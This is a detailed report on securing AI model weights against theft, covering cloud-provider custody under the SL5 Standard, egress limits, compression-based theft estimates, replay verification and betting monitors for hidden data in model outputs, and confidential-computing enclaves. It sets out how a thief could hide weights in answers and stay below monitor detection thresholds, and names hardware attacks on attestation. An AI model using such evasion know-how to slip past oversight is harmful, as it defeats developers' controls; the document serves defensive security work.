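The SL5 Standard addresses its requirements to "the organization", which sets clearance levels, chooses the outbound limit and decides which models are covered. This works well for a lab that owns its datacenter. When Anthropic's weights run on Amazon's machines, there are two organisations, and it isn't obvious which one a given rule applies to.

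The custodian rule, for example, requires at least one custodian to take part in sensitive operations on the weights. An Anthropic employee couldn't do this directly on Amazon Bedrock, where developers have no access to the accounts. AWS could appoint its own custodians, but then the developer would depend on AWS's vetting. The physical access rule creates a similar problem for AWS, whose technicians would need an escort in their own datacenter if they lacked custodian clearance.

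It is also unclear who should approve the site. The draft lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify that a facility meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues already doubt whether self-certification gives enough assurance compared with government accreditation. If a separate company provides the site, the developer might have to accept that provider's own certification, even though the provider has a commercial interest in passing.

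The draft does let developers screen outside staff and use contracts to pass security requirements on to suppliers and their subcontractors. These tools suit a firm that delivers chips or maintains equipment, but a cloud provider holds complete sets of the weights for months and controls the machines they run on.

In practice, most of these questions don't arise under version 0.1 because it keeps covered models away from the public. A developer could sell a less capable model through several clouds and keep its best one in an enclave, but the questions will arise once it wants to sell the best one too.

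### How far laboratories are from the boundary

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, security reviews found both companies highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

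Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, since an outsider can't see most of a company's defences. OpenAI did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not verify the report. But Anthropic's own account is similar. According to Faisal, the company said in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, as outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no developer of the most advanced models meets the necessary standard.

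The mention of insiders may help explain a rating just below SL3, since SL3 is also meant to stop insiders. The dispute over encrypted links also seems less important, because a state that wants the weights of a laboratory at SL3 probably doesn't need to break the encryption between two datacenters. It could bribe an employee or exploit a flaw in ordinary software.

For now, better control over staff and software would protect these companies more than banning links between sites. But they are choosing their sites now. The task force behind the SL5 Standard wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is enough time to tighten access rules but not to move a datacenter. A laboratory that decided to switch while training a covered model across sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta would have to disconnect the two sites and continue with the chips at one of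 them.

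## Limiting and checking what leaves the servers

A model's weights are very large and its answers are very small. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average chatbot user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples is as large as a day's answers for 33 million people. Developers can exploit this difference with an egress limit, a cap on how fast data may leave the servers. A thief who has to send the weights over the network then needs a minimum amount of time:

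time to steal = size of the weights / data sent out unnoticed per day

An intruder who can send out one gigabyte per day unnoticed needs 1,000 days to steal the one-terabyte model. By then the developer may have found the intruder or released a better model. The limit works no matter how the intruder got in, so it can still help after other defences have failed.

### Anthropic's limits

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its servers. They are among more than 100 security controls, many of which follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations, but Anthropic singled out the egress controls as more specific to protecting weights. If its security systems detect unusual traffic that might contain weights, they can block it. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until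 stealing the weights unnoticed becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has taken over much of its network. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to work out what data leaves its internal systems, which it says helped it detect and respond to attacks.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put egress controls first in a list of ten notable protections for weights. It said they make copying "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than its 2025 goal. The controls were still on the list in August, according to a summary on a security blog, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps. It also expected the weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity at providers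 whose security is not equally mature.

Anthropic's descriptions give no figure for the limit. A low limit is hard to set because the servers must still send customers their answers. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or 3 terabytes per day in total. If an intruder could replace all of that text with weights, the one-terabyte model could be copied out in eight hours. In practice, customers would notice gibberish in their answers, and simple filters can detect text that doesn't look like language. The intruder therefore has to hide the weights in normal-looking answers, a technique called steganography, which leaves much less room for stolen data.

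### Estimates from 16 years to seven minutes

Brown and colleagues estimate how long such a theft would take for a model similar to GPT-4. They assume 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. The intruder has taken over the server and can read the weights, but can't carry a drive out of the building. The defender checks that all outgoing data has the format of ordinary answers, so the thief has to collect the data through fake user accounts. The time in days is

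(size of the weights × fraction left after compression) / (data per account per day × number of accounts × share of the data that can hide weights)

At the upper end of their assumptions, the thief has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. These inputs give the following times:

| What each user receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
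| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues also assume that the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of discovering the theft on any given day. With text alone, a thief who wants the full weights then has a 0.2 percent chance of finishing undetected, while one who compresses them has an 83 percent chance. The second figure falls to 15 percent if the daily chance of discovery is 1 percent. A thief who sends more data per day should also be easier to notice, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge their model leaves out.

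The type of output affects these estimates even more than compression does. A single image per day cuts the time by a factor of 51. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from those that produce images, audio and video, with a narrow link between them. The language model's servers would then send out little more than text, even if customers received video.

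### Smaller, damaged copies

Services already compress weights, often to four bits each, but they need the compressed model to run quickly. A thief can accept slow decompression that takes a lot of computation because it only has to happen once. Brown and colleagues tested much stronger compression on two small open models, rebuilt the weights, and trained them briefly to repair some of the damage. They measured the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

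| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The repair training used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01 percent of what the developer had used to train the model. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6, so the copy's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

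The larger model degraded much more, perhaps because it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The smaller model was also damaged more than its MMLU score indicates. On ordinary web text, its 1.15-bit copy typically assigned the correct next token about a third less probability than the original.

Brown and colleagues suggest that bigger models may be easier to compress, and that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160-fold. They base that estimate only on how close the compressed weights were to the originals, and did not test the compressed model's answers. The 32-fold compression in the time estimates means half a bit per weight, slightly less than the lowest level in the table. If the weights were compressed only about fivefold, the mildest level for Qwen2-7B, the theft with text and images would take 22 days instead of 3.7. Many current models also can't be compressed as much because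 they already use fewer bits per weight. Kimi K3 uses about 4.5, so storing it at half a bit per weight would shrink it ninefold.

Even so, developers should base an egress limit on the smallest useful copy of a model, which may be much smaller than the original file. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, the one-terabyte model would fill 144 gigabytes, so a limit that seemed to make copying it out take at least 1,000 days would guarantee only 144 days.

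### How much damage a copy can take

If a thief compresses a stolen model to about one bit per weight and then retrains it, the copy probably shares hardly any exact weight values with the original. Sun and colleagues define a model as its weights plus its architecture, so under their definition the copy would be a different model. But a thief who did this to Qwen2-1.5B would keep almost all of the model's measured knowledge for a tiny fraction of the training cost, so a developer who wants to prevent theft has to count such a copy as the model.

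More heavily damaged copies may not be worth stealing. The 7-billion-weight model at 1.5 bits takes up about 1.3 gigabytes and scores 48.5. The smaller model at 2.03 bits takes up about 0.4 gigabytes and scores 55.5, so a thief would do better to take the smaller model and damage it less. A copy is probably not worth stealing if the thief could get the same capabilities more easily elsewhere, for instance from an openly released model.

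The answer can differ between abilities. A copy that writes clumsy prose is still dangerous if it has kept knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A general test such as MMLU can't show whether the copy has kept such knowledge, and Brown and colleagues did not test dangerous abilities separately.

### Changing the weights to protect them

As one defence, Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress. They trained a model with a penalty for similarities between the rows of its matrices, which compression exploits. This made the model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, so a theft that would have taken 100 days might take 110. The results were also noisy.

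Another defence is to change the weights regularly without changing what the model does. Part of the attention step depends only on the product of two matrices, so the server can multiply one by a third matrix and the other by that third matrix's inverse, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. If the server does this at regular intervals, pieces of a matrix that leak on different days no longer fit together. But an attacker can convert the pieces to a common form. Brown and colleagues recovered a useful layer this way with only tens of training steps, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

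With this trick, two replicas could have different numbers in every attention layer and still give the same answers, apart from rounding. They would be one model represented by two different sets of numbers, like the eight-bit and four-bit versions of Mistral's model.

Brown and colleagues favour a third defence, forensic watermarking, which hides a 128-bit message in a layer by slightly changing randomly chosen weights. The message records when and where that copy of the model was in use, such as the datacenter or server. The watermark doesn't slow the theft. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the hidden bits were wrong, few enough for an error-correcting code to recover the whole message.

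If a developer's model runs in several companies' datacenters, the watermark could show which copy leaked, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether someone could remove it on purpose. The test they did run was also much gentler than the compression and billion-token retraining in the same study, so it doesn't show that the watermark would survive that method of theft.

### Replaying the answers

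An egress limit only restricts how much data leaves, but the developer can also check whether the model produced the answers being sent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes running this check on a separate server. The method relies on the random numbers that the software uses to pick each token according to the model's probabilities. A formula generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them.

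The check has three stages:

1. A gateway records each prompt and answer, the seed, and the versions of the model and software.
2. The verification server takes a random sample of these records and recalculates the choice of each token.
3. The security team investigates if too many tokens differ from what the seed should have produced.

The verifier reads the prompt and the recorded answer in one pass, as in prefill, and checks each token given the recorded text before it. If the verifier generated the answer again instead, a single different token early on would change everything after it and make comparing the two texts useless. Checking also takes much less computing power than generating the answer did, because chips typically process tokens 3 to 10 times faster in prefill.

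Rinberg and colleagues describe weight theft as a game between a thief, who controls the server and has a partner outside, and a defender. The game starts with a random seed and a random string of bits, which stands for the weights. The thief writes an answer meant to carry the string. A program called the warden, which is given the seed, then flags the answer or lets it pass. If the answer passes, the partner tries to reconstruct the string, and the thief wins only if every bit is correct. The partner has the seed in one version of the game but not in another, which is harder for the thief. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and keeps the thief's chance of winning close to that of a random guess.

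The number of tokens the warden accepts at each position therefore limits how much information the thief can send, whatever the hiding method. A choice among k acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ k bits, so one option allows no information, two allow one bit, and eight allow three. Without a warden, the thief could pick any token in the vocabulary, which gives about 16 bits per position. Adding up the limits for every position gives the most that an answer could leak.

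### Why honest replays differ

If replays were exact, the warden could accept only one token at each position, and the thief couldn't hide any data in the choice of tokens. But replays can differ because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

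AI chips keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions, and the order can change with the number of requests they process together. Caching also affects the order, and in a mixture of experts a tiny difference may send a token to another expert. These differences usually don't affect the text, but occasionally they change which word is picked. Suppose the software picks "basketball" if a random number is below that word's probability, and "baseball" if it is slightly above. If the random number is 0.7000, a probability of 0.7001 gives "basketball" and one of 0.6999 gives "baseball".

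Rinberg and colleagues measured how often this happens by sending OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. They arranged the answers as a tree that branches where answers that begin the same way diverge. About 95 percent of the points in the tree had only one continuation, and most of the others had two. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, 99.8 percent of the points had only one. The difference suggests that most of the variation comes from how a large service runs its models.

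The warden therefore has to tolerate mismatches that rounding could explain. It estimates how likely ordinary rounding differences would have been to produce the recorded token with the given seed, and counts the token as safe if the estimate is high enough. This estimate gave about 0.1 percent of honest tokens the most suspicious score, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second check. An unlikely token counts as suspicious if it is among the model's top few choices, typically the top eight, and as dangerous if it is not.

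### A slowdown of 200 times

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with roughly 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted the tokens that the warden would have accepted at each position and calculated the most that any thief could send, rather than testing particular ways of hiding data. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, that maximum was less than 0.5 percent of what a thief could send without the check, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long.

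The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract has 10⁻², which is 1 percent, while the list of contributions has 10⁻² percent, or one token in 10,000. The charts give the rate in percent, so the smaller figure is probably right. If errors were independent, at least one token would be wrongly flagged in 99 percent of honest 500-token answers at the higher rate, and in about 5 percent at the lower rate.

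The paper's main example, a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out "1000Gb" per day, also has a mistake in its units. "Gb" means gigabits, so the service would send 125 gigabytes per day, and stealing the model would take 8 days without the check and at least 1,600 with it. But the paper gives about 1 day and more than 200 days, which is correct for 1,000 gigabytes. Another calculation in the paper uses one terabyte of text per day, so Rinberg and colleagues must have meant gigabytes.

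The 200-day figure applies to a thief who wants every bit. The string in the game is random and so can't be compressed, but Brown and colleagues later showed that weights can shrink a lot if some damage is acceptable. Cutting the one-terabyte model to 1.15 bits per weight would reduce the 200 days to 29. The check would still help, since the same theft would take only a few hours without it.

Checking a small random sample of messages can be enough to detect stolen data. If 1 percent of messages carried stolen data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 would have about the same chance of including at least 100. At one terabyte per day and two kilobytes per message, the service sends 500 million messages daily, so even the larger sample is 0.0025 percent of them.

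The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The thief can't predict which answers the verifier will check.
- The thief can't choose the seeds, because the choice of seed could itself carry data.
- The thief can't send signals in other ways, such as by varying the delay between words.
- The verifier is honest and doesn't leak the weights itself.

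The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an intruder who has taken over one server may be able to take over another. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the verifier can be slow and simple, can run on separate hardware with its own staff, and needs to send out only its verdicts. But the verifier needs its own complete copy of the weights, which the developer also has to protect.

The verifier must also be able to repeat the process that produced the answers. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely proposal, which gives a thief more room to hide data in the output. The tests used ordinary decoding, but Rinberg and colleagues expect that the method can be adapted to speculative decoding.

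A developer can use the same system to find bugs, because a faulty server also produces tokens that don't match the seed. It might well have caught the compiler bug that made some of Claude's servers choose wrong tokens in 2025. But Claude runs on three families of chips, and replaying an answer on a different kind of chip would probably produce more innocent mismatches, making a thief's harder to spot. On Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic doesn't see customers' text, AWS would have to run the verifier, so the company that operates the servers would also be checking them.

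### A test after every response

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the scores of many tokens into an alarm. An alarm triggered by the first dangerous token would soon go off by accident on a busy service. But a rule that tolerates occasional mismatches might let a thief send out a little data in every answer.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, solve this with a method that resembles betting. The monitor starts with one unit of play money. Before each response, it bets that the response will contain a suspicious mismatch. The odds are based on honest traffic, so the monitor can't make money on average unless something has changed.

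Suppose 10 percent of honest responses contain such a mismatch. At the highest stake the method allows, the monitor multiplies its money by 5.5 if the next response has one and by 0.5 if it doesn't. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. The monitor starts with 1 unit and raises an alarm if it reaches 200. Four mismatches in a row would be enough, since they would turn 1 unit into 915. By Ville's inequality, fair bets starting from 1 have at most a 0.5 percent chance of reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Another 0.5 percent covers the risk of having measured the honest rate wrongly, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

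Counting every mismatch would be almost useless, because between 41 and 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one. The monitor therefore takes into account how close the choice was. Honest replays differed in roughly 10 to 40 percent of the closest choices but in less than 0.1 percent of the clearest ones. The monitor runs seven bets, each with a different definition of a close choice, and averages the winnings.

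Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the detector on four models with simulated streams of 250 responses. It never raised a false alarm, and when the thief did not know the seed, it detected the leak in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. They also tested the 2025 classifier with an alarm at the first dangerous token. That alarm went off on nearly all honest streams and missed this kind of leak completely. They chose the alarm rule themselves, so the result mainly shows that the way scores are combined matters, rather than refuting the earlier work.

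A thief who knows the seed can change only tokens that were close calls anyway. This is much harder to detect, as the results at the highest leak rate tested for each model show:

| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Leak, in bits per token | Streams with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
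| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models are mixtures of experts. Their honest replays differ more often, which makes a thief's leaks harder to detect. The choice of experts may be the cause, but four models are too few to show it. At leak rates of around 0.01 bits per token or less, the monitor missed almost every leak on all four models.

These rates are slow for stealing a whole model. At 0.03 bits per token, the one-terabyte model would take about 267 trillion tokens. A service that sends out a terabyte of text per day, at roughly four bytes per token, would need almost three years even if every answer carried stolen data. Compressing the model to 1.15 bits per weight would cut this to about five months.

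Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that small secrets are harder to protect. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 30 responses of the length in their test, so no realistic limit on the size of answers would prevent it. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights and then needs only the key. The same would apply to someone who had recorded encrypted traffic between datacenters. Developers therefore need to keep encryption keys where the servers that answer users can't read them.

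The developer has to measure the honest rate while the servers are known to be clean, and again whenever the hardware, software or mix of prompts changes. A model that runs on several kinds of chips therefore needs separate measurements for each. Developers can also make hidden data harder to decode by withholding the probabilities of alternative tokens from users. The thief's partner in these tests needed those probabilities, although a slower decoding method could work without them.

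### Ten thousand small leaks

An attacker who controls many servers can take less from each one. Rinberg and colleagues mention a case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, which is only 100 megabytes per server for the one-terabyte model. The table assumes an egress limit of one gigabyte per server per day and a thief who can use all of it.

| Servers the thief controls | What each one sends | Time to steal 1 TB |
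|---|---|---|
| 1, with access to the full checkpoint | 1 TB | 1,000 days |
| 8, which together run one copy | 125 GB | 125 days |
| 64, which run eight copies | 15.6 GB | 16 days |
| 10,000 | 100 MB | 2.4 hours |

Dividing one copy of the model among eight servers makes it harder to steal for a thief who can read only the chips' memory, because the thief has to take over all eight. But the thief can then send data out over eight connections at once. Adding more copies only helps the thief, because each one adds connections but no new data to steal.

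A limit on each server is therefore not enough. The developer also needs a limit on the total from all servers, and it can't be lower than the honest traffic. If 10,000 servers together send customers one terabyte per day, each sends an average of 100 megabytes. Even if the developer capped every server at that amount, a thief who controlled them all could send out one terabyte a day. To reduce theft further, the developer has to check the answers, which limits how much of the permitted traffic can carry stolen data.

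Monitoring many servers raises a similar problem. If the developer ran a separate betting monitor on each of 10,000 servers, and each had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, around 100 could go off by mistake. Raising the alarm threshold from 200 to 2 million would keep the combined risk of a false alarm from chance winnings at 0.5 percent, but each monitor would need about 2.7 times as many responses to detect the same leak. A single monitor for all the servers would avoid this, but it could miss a leak from one compromised server among the normal responses of the other 9,999. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that no way of combining the evidence is best against every thief.

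Strict limits inside the network would stop the service from working. In the 64-chip example, a new server has to load 125 gigabytes of weights before it can handle requests, which would take 125 days at one gigabyte per day. Training across buildings and updating weights in reinforcement learning also require much faster transfers than this. The developer therefore has to allow fast traffic among all the machines that exchange weights and limit what leaves the group. An intruder on any of these machines can then quickly move the weights to whichever one has the least restricted connection to the outside. The SL5 Standard's one-facility rule keeps this group small but prevents most training across sites.

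When other companies run the model, each controls its own connections. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 was available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service. A thief could in theory take a quarter of the weights from each of the four and stay below every limit, but breaking into four companies is much harder than breaking into one. The more realistic danger is that one provider has a looser limit, because a thief could target that provider and avoid the stricter limits at the other three.

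## Encrypting weights in use and proving what the hardware runs

Egress limits and replay checks slow down an intruder who can already read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to stop an intruder from reading them at all, even one with full control of the server's operating system. The hardware keeps a program and its data in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that other software on the machine can't read. This kind of enclave is a chip feature, whereas the SL5 Standard's Weight Enclave is an isolated network.

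*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how to serve a model from such enclaves. The design assumes that the developer who owns the weights, the user who owns the prompts and the provider who runs the machines don't trust one another. Computing on encrypted numbers is still too slow for large models, so the weights have to be decrypted for the chips to use them. The developer can control where this happens.

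### From the stored file to the answer

A protected server goes through these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the provider keeps the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The provider starts an enclave with a program that can run models but contains no secrets. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The enclave sends an attestation to a key server. This is a statement that contains the hash and a new public key from the enclave, signed with a key that only the hardware can use.
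4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If both are in order, it encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.
6. The user's prompt arrives encrypted. The enclave decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

The last step is optional, because a developer can protect the weights and still let the provider see the prompts. NVIDIA's reference design also keeps the model encrypted until attestation succeeds.

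The AI chip is separate from the server's main processor, which complicates step 5. In one design, only the AI chip can decrypt the weights, and the processor passes on data it can't read. In the other, an enclave on the processor decrypts the weights in protected memory and encrypts them again for the AI chip. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips use the second design and need an Intel or AMD processor with its own enclave.

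An attestation shows which program is running, but the program may still have a bug that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to inspect the source code and compile it themselves, to check that they get the same program. The developer also has to remove old versions with known flaws from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could run one, obtain the key with a genuine attestation and then exploit the flaw.

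### Every chip and every link

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the AI chip as a single device and leave the links between chips out of their design. A model split across many chips needs those links protected too. Thiergart and colleagues require the chips in a Weight Enclave to authenticate each other before they exchange data, without relying on the host computer. The chips must also encrypt everything they send to one another.

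How much a single unprotected chip would expose depends on how the operator has divided the model. In the 64-chip example, the unprotected chip would expose its 15.6 gigabytes of weights and the complete activations that pass through it. In a training run that uses only full sharding, one unprotected chip or link would expose the whole model.

NVIDIA has extended its protection with each generation of chips, first to the links between them and then to a whole rack:

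| Generation | Largest protected group | Links between AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Eight AI chips and four switches in one server | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | Eight AI chips in one server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 AI chips and 36 processors in one rack | Encrypted |

NVIDIA left out encryption between the AI chips in Hopper servers for speed, although attestation covers the switches that connect them. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* rules out protecting only some of the chips in a server, but the developer still has to make sure that every server in the group is protected.

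The one-terabyte model could run on a single Blackwell server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of a B200 chip as 183 gigabytes. Each of the server's eight chips could hold 125 gigabytes of weights, with 58 left for the cache and other data. The 64-chip version would need eight such servers but would fit in one Vera Rubin rack.

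NVIDIA already sold 72-chip racks with Blackwell chips, but the Grace processors in those racks seem to have prevented a rack-sized enclave. A reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* explains that NVIDIA finalized Grace's design before Arm had finished its specification for enclaves. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* reports that NVIDIA credits the new Vera processor with making a rack-sized enclave possible.

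Larger groups are harder to protect. Blackwell's confidential mode blocks direct transfers between an AI chip's memory and the network, so data for another server has to go through both servers' processors. Asad and Grunseid expect this to complicate services that send the key-value cache from a prefill group to a decode group, but they didn't measure the delay. A newer standard could bring the network card into the protected area and remove the detour, once the hardware and drivers support it.

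Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* lists efficient attestation and key management among the problems that still need work for clusters of AI chips. Frequent hardware failures are one reason both are difficult. For very risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. In a large datacenter where servers fail every day, replacements would need the key so often that the key server would rarely be offline.

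### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 chips.

| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answers from one chip, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answers from one chip, with standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Answers from four chips with tensor parallelism | 1.5% |
| Answers from eight chips with tensor parallelism | About 3% |
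| The same, with short answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Training on eight chips, 16-bit | 13% |
| Training on eight chips, 8-bit | 24% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the calculations themselves. One delay comes from the commands the processor sends to the AI chip, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer. A common inference program sent about 185 commands for each step of an answer, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. The standard software in the table also made the chip wait while each new token went back to the processor, and the adapted version fixed that too.

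The other slowdown comes from encrypting the links, which reduced their bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent. The lower bandwidth affects tensor parallelism most because its chips exchange data in every layer. When Asad and Grunseid lengthened the prompts from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the slowdown rose from 9 to 14.5 percent for a model that split its attention step between chips, but fell from 11 to 2 percent for one that didn't.

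Using four chips instead of eight halved the overhead of encryption and kept 94 percent of the speed. Each chip then holds a quarter of the weights instead of an eighth, so an attacker who defeats one chip's protection gets twice as many of them.

NVIDIA's own tests had similar results. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed, and its measurements for a model with 397 billion weights on newer B300 chips show losses between 1.0 and 7.5 percent. These losses seem small enough for most services, though a developer would notice a 13 percent slowdown in a training run that takes months.

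### Gaps in the hardware

Thiergart and colleagues name three weaknesses in current AI chips. The first is that Blackwell's isolation depends on an enclave in the host processor. They want the AI chip to control access to its own memory, so that it can block the host even if an attacker has full control of it. Vera Rubin replaces the Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA's own, but the processor is still part of the protected group, so this dependence may remain.

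They also criticise chip makers for excluding physical attacks. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks and promises protection against basic ones, such as a device inserted into a memory or chip connection to read the traffic.

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with Intel and AMD enclaves. Using less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory, they extracted secrets that included keys for signing attestations, and could make a job appear to be running on a protected NVIDIA chip when it was not. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

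A forged attestation is especially dangerous for weights because the key server would send the key to an unprotected machine. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to specific machines in known buildings. Guards and cameras are also still needed, but at a cloud datacenter the provider supplies them. For now, confidential computing protects weights much better from a provider's system administrators than from a technician with unsupervised physical access to the machines.

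The third weakness is that an attacker may be able to combine permitted operations to leak data. Running a model ordinarily involves multiplying vectors by matrices. Multiplying the input (1, 0) by the matrix A from the tensor parallelism example, whose rows are (1, 4) and (3, −5), gives A's first row, (1, 4). This is harmless while the result stays inside the chip, but if the host can also request the result, the two permitted operations together reveal part of the weights.

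One remedy, from a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, is for the chip to accept operations only in an approved order. Another is to merge many operations into one larger program and verify that it can't leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure either approach is practical for training or for research on a model's internal workings. They also want chips that erase their secrets when they detect tampering, and leave open whether manufacturers can deliver suitable chips in time.

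### Who holds the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key server.

| Location | Main advantage | Who might still get the key |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's key service, in the developer's account | Easy to set up, often with built-in support for enclaves | The provider, or someone who takes over the account and changes the access rules |
| The developer's own machine | The provider can't change the rules | Someone who breaks into that machine or exploits a mistake in how it checks attestations |
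| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected hardware | Someone who defeats the enclave |

The first option gives little protection against the provider, because the provider controls both the encrypted file and the service that can decrypt it. On Amazon Bedrock, where developers can't access the account that holds their models, encryption would keep the weights from AWS only if AWS didn't control the key server.

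Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's advice for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the third option. That option is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they restart. For dangerous models, the developer might also train inside an enclave, so its own staff never have direct access to the weights.

Someone also has to check the attestations. NVIDIA offers a service that compares the evidence from the AI chip and the processor with known good values. A developer who uses it has to trust NVIDIA both to build the chip properly and to judge whether it is genuine. Checking independently takes expertise that many organisations lack. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, reported by VentureBeat, 84 percent of respondents had problems validating attestations.

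On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal for developers who run models on dedicated servers in other companies' datacenters (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). NVIDIA says the developer operates and verifies the servers, while the company that owns them stays outside the trusted boundary. This gives the developer more control than earlier arrangements, but the owner still has physical access, so the weaknesses described above still apply.

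Checking is harder when a model runs on different chips from several providers. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, with different software for each, so a key server for all of them would need a separate list of approved programs for each platform and a way to verify each platform's form of attestation. Intel's *Confidential Computing* describes a secure channel from Intel processors to any manufacturer's AI chips, provided the chips use a common type of connection. This could reduce some of these differences.

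Some AI chips have no enclave of their own. A provider can attach such a chip to the processor's enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because the data travels to the chip unencrypted. If only one provider used this method, its copy of the weights would be the easiest to steal. With separate keys for each provider, the developer could still stop issuing that provider's key without interrupting the others.

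### Does a provider with encrypted weights hold the model?

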